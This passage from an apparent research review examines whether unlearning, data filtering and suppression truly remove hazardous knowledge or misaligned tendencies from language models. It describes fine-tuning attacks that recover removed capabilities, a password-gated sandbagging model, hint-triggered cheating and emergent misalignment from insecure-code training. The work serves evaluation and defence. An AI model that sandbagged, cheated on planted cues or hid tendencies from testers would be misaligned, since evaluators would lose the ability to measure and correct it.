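A milder attack gives better evidence of retention. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text, the circuit-breaker models quickly regained the hazardous knowledge, but the filtered models did not improve. The text evidently could not teach this knowledge to a model of the same size and design that lacked it, so the circuit-breaker models must have retained it.

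The filtered models' resistance failed in other tests. Attacks that adjusted the models' internal vectors were surprisingly effective at raising scores on the multiple-choice questions, but they did not raise scores on the version without visible answer options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests from the attack. If so, the scores recovered without the models regaining the knowledge.

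The filtered models also did well on 1,000 questions when the prompt included a scientific abstract with the answer. Circuit breakers prevented this, and combining them with filtering gave the best resistance to most attacks. But no defense withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. This is a serious weakness in a safeguard, but it isn't evidence of hidden knowledge, because a model can take the answer from the supplied text.

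### How quickly an ignorant model can learn

Later tests showed that a model trained on filtered data can sometimes catch up after very little training. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered Deep Ignorance model on the test questions themselves instead of on scientific papers, and its score on those questions passed 60% after about 150 updates.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for hazardous knowledge. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text and trained models of four sizes on the rest. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. They also tried suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining by following every 50 ordinary updates with one step that makes medical text less probable. The table gives these token counts in millions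 for the best attack they found on each model.

| Parameters | Filtering only | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The largest filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens, about one three-thousandth of what the Deep Ignorance models withstood. The difference in measurement may explain this gap, since the difference in model size can hardly do so. A model can predict medical papers better as soon as it has learned their style and vocabulary, but it needs facts to answer questions. Restoring a low loss on hazardous text is therefore much weaker evidence of retention than restoring correct answers.

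Suppression made the largest model about 20 times slower to learn than filtering alone did. Like the scrubbed BERT-Tiny model described earlier, the suppressed model easily meets the standard for removal, but it may not contain less medical knowledge than the filtered model. Glarou and Jaggi do not settle whether the two models differ in the knowledge they contain or in how that knowledge is organized.

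Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found a clear case of fine-tuning giving models performance they had never had. They trained networks to predict missing parts of protein sequences and left out all viral proteins, along with their close relatives in the strictest version. The filtered networks did worse on viral proteins than unfiltered ones, and the gap grew with network size. Fine-tuning on the missing families closed this gap almost completely, at a cost of 47 to 79 dollars for the largest network, which had 3 billion parameters.

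The repair took less than half a percent of the computation used to train that network, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. So an amount of training that is small relative to pretraining can be plenty for a model that already knows the surrounding subject. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a single fine-tuning run like those in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about 50 dollars if the attacker already had suitable data. The data may be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues note that the hazardous-knowledge datasets and tests they used had cost more than 200,000 dollars to make.

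The same comparison can also give opposite results on different datasets. *UNO* (2025) trains unlearned image generators on 20 examples of the forgotten class for 50 updates, and does the same with a generator retrained without that class. Every unlearned generator then produced less of the forgotten class than the retrained one on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of faces. These were single runs, but they suggest that a developer can't assume a finding about retention on one dataset will hold on another.

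### Looking for the remains

In very small networks, researchers can look for the forgotten material directly. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), Kodama, Cohen and colleagues trained two-layer networks to recognize whether any of several groups of inputs was fully switched on. Each group, called a clause, stands for a concept, and its pattern is visible in the weights.

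One clause was erased in three ways. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the clause. The task-vector method works out how extra training on the clause would change the weights and makes the opposite change. Distillation trains a student network to imitate the original on data without the clause. The table shows the median number of fine-tuning passes, up to a limit of 60, before the network again detected 80% of the cases of the erased clause.

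| Erased by | Training on the erased clause | Training on other clauses | Training on all clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 37 (54% of runs never) | 9 |
| Task vector | 10 | 14 (17% of runs never) | 10 |
| Distillation | 17 | never | never |

The distilled student shows that training on the other clauses does not teach the erased one. The same training revived the clause in the other networks, so they must have kept some of it. The weights confirm this, since gradient ascent and the task vector left the original weight pattern almost unchanged, while the student's weights were unrelated to it.

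Kodama and colleagues considered two explanations for the recovery. Erasure might be so shallow that almost any small disturbance undoes it. Alternatively, training on other clauses might push the weights back the way they came, because the clauses share features. To decide between them, they took the change d during fine-tuning and measured how much of it lay along the line between the erased and the original weights:

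parallel fraction = ‖d∥‖ / ‖d‖

where d∥ is the part of d along that line. For a clause with four inputs, a random change would average about 0.42. The measured averages for erased clauses were between 0.97 and 1.00, and Kodama and colleagues conclude that the evidence favors directed reversal.

The result is strong evidence against random drift, but weaker evidence that training specifically undid the erasure. The fraction was nearly as high, 0.91 to 1.00, for clauses that nobody had tried to erase. The fraction also doesn't measure whether the weights moved toward the original or away from it. If training tends to raise or lower all the weights of a clause together, the fraction would be high in either case.

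In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied a network that compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. They trained it to stop reconstructing one feature and measured how well its output still separated inputs with the feature from inputs without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppression lowered the score to 0.505. Restoring a single number, the constant added before the output, raised it to 0.815, so most of the signal had remained just below the output's threshold.

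In another test, removing the minus sign from negative scores raised the output, but the separation score was 0.159 because the output was now usually larger when the feature was absent. The increase could be mistaken for recovery. Tests on language models can mislead in the same way. A model that begins to comply with every request may produce confident answers that a judge counts as harmful, even though it no longer retains the correct ones.

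The hidden signal survived in this experiment partly because the researchers froze the layer that encodes it. When that layer could train as fast as the rest, restoring the constant had no effect (0.501), and a linear probe of the internal state did little better than guessing, though more flexible predictors still found traces of the signal. Whether suppression hides a feature or weakens it therefore depends on which weights can change.

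A difference between an unlearned model and a retrained one need not be a leftover at all. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, consider two models with identical outputs but different internal features φ. If only the last layer trains, one update on an example x changes the output on another example x′ by

−η g φ(x) · φ(x′)

where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. Since the outputs agree, g is the same for both models. But the product φ(x) · φ(x′) can differ, so the models can disagree after a single step.

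An unlearned model may differ from a retrained one because it lacks something the retrained model learned. Dolgova and colleagues prove that deleting even a tiny share of the data can cause a retrained model to learn a feature that the original never had. They also deleted a fifth of an image classifier's training data, then trained a new last layer on each model to recognize flowers. The retrained model reached 90.3% accuracy, while models from eight unlearning methods ranged from 75.5% to 89.7%. An evaluator who compares relearning speeds should therefore not assume that every difference from the retrained model is due to retained information about the forgotten data.

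Failed attacks can also mislead. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) added circuit breakers to a language model already trained to answer science questions correctly only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, none of the attempts in their main test, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19% of the lost accuracy. With the password, accuracy was within 0.04 of its original level, so the skill was, in their words, "gated, not destroyed". An evaluator who didn't know about the password could easily have concluded that the skill was gone.

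The choice of score again changed the result for another circuit-breaker model, released by other researchers. Scoring only the answers suggested that an attack had recovered 89% of the skill, but the figure was 35% when Le and colleagues also required coherent text.

### From compliance to inclination

Almost all of these experiments measure whether a model answers hazardous questions or fulfils harmful requests. A model that again answers questions about pathogens correctly has regained a capability, and one that again obeys harmful instructions has regained a readiness to comply. Neither result shows how the model would behave if nobody asked for anything harmful.

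The return of a behavior is also weaker evidence of retention for propensities than for facts. Precise facts come from a small part of the training text, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, but propensities such as toxicity or compliance do not depend on such facts. They attacked models that other researchers had trained on text filtered for harmful content, and these models were not consistently harder to fine-tune than models trained on unfiltered text. If a model with much less exposure to a behavior learns it just as readily, P(return | absent) is high, and a quick return is little evidence that the model had retained the behavior.

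To test whether a model retains a tendency, researchers would have to train the tendency into it, suppress it and see whether it comes back. Few have done this. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They taught gpt-oss-20b to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer. They then suppressed the cheating with three methods: fine-tuning on honest answers; GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning; and their own method, PEARL, which also makes the model continue from half-finished cheating answers and rewards it for ending correctly.

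The table shows how often the hint changed a correct answer to the planted wrong one. This happened 70.3% of the time with the taught model and 26.1% of the time with the ordinary model, before any of this training.

| Suppressed by | After suppression | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After up to 2,000 cheating examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
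| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

Some of the cheating returned after unrelated training, but every suppressed model still cheated less than the ordinary one. The increase could mean that the taught tendency was resurfacing, or just that the suppression was fading and the model was drifting back toward its normal susceptibility to hints. A useful control would be an ordinary model that had undergone the same suppression without ever learning to cheat.

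Retraining on cheating examples gives no better evidence of retention. He and colleagues had originally used 2,000 examples, a fifth of them without hints, to raise the cheating rate from 26.1% to 70.3%. Retraining the suppressed models on a similar number left their rates between 21.8% and 36.3%. If the training settings were comparable, the suppressed models were harder to train to cheat than a model that had never been trained to do so.

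He and colleagues also studied a broader tendency, closer to what people mean by a disposition. After they fine-tuned the same model on insecure code, it gave harmful answers to unrelated, harmless prompts, such as suggesting expired medications in response to a complaint of boredom. On a set of such prompts, 29.5% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on general safety data reduced this to 3.8%, and PEARL reduced it to 1.0%.

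Training on another 18,000 examples of insecure code raised the rate to 14.8% in the fine-tuned model, while the PEARL model stayed below 2%. Unrelated reasoning data hardly changed the rate. The tendency came back only under the kind of training that had created it, so its return can't show whether the model had retained the tendency or learned it again.

### Tendencies that training creates

Training on insecure code shows why a behavior that appears after fine-tuning shouldn't be assumed to have been there before. Models trained this way can make hostile remarks or give harmful advice about medications, although the code examples contain neither. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because narrow training produces broad misbehavior. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently across repeated runs in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared mostly in the largest models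 and late in training, after they had already learned the coding task.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tests whether fine-tuning only strips away safety training and exposes misbehavior that was already there. It uses a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before further training, this model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, and only in a few narrow areas. After fine-tuning on incorrect answers, it became broadly misaligned, about as much as the safety-trained version did.

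The safety training was therefore not suppressing an existing broad tendency. The model probably could already write such answers, since ordinary text contains plenty of bad advice and villains, and fine-tuning seems to have made it tend to write them. A researcher who ran the same training on a defended model and saw the same answers would be wrong to conclude that the defense had hidden a malicious disposition. This mistake is especially likely with long attacks, because they give a new tendency more time to develop.

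A model may still retain a behavior that doesn't appear in testing. The cheating model in the experiment by He and colleagues answered normally whenever the prompt contained no hint, but cheated most of the time when it did. The researchers knew which hints to test because they had planted them. A developer looking for an unknown tendency has no such list, so a clean result may only mean that none of the test prompts contained the right cue.
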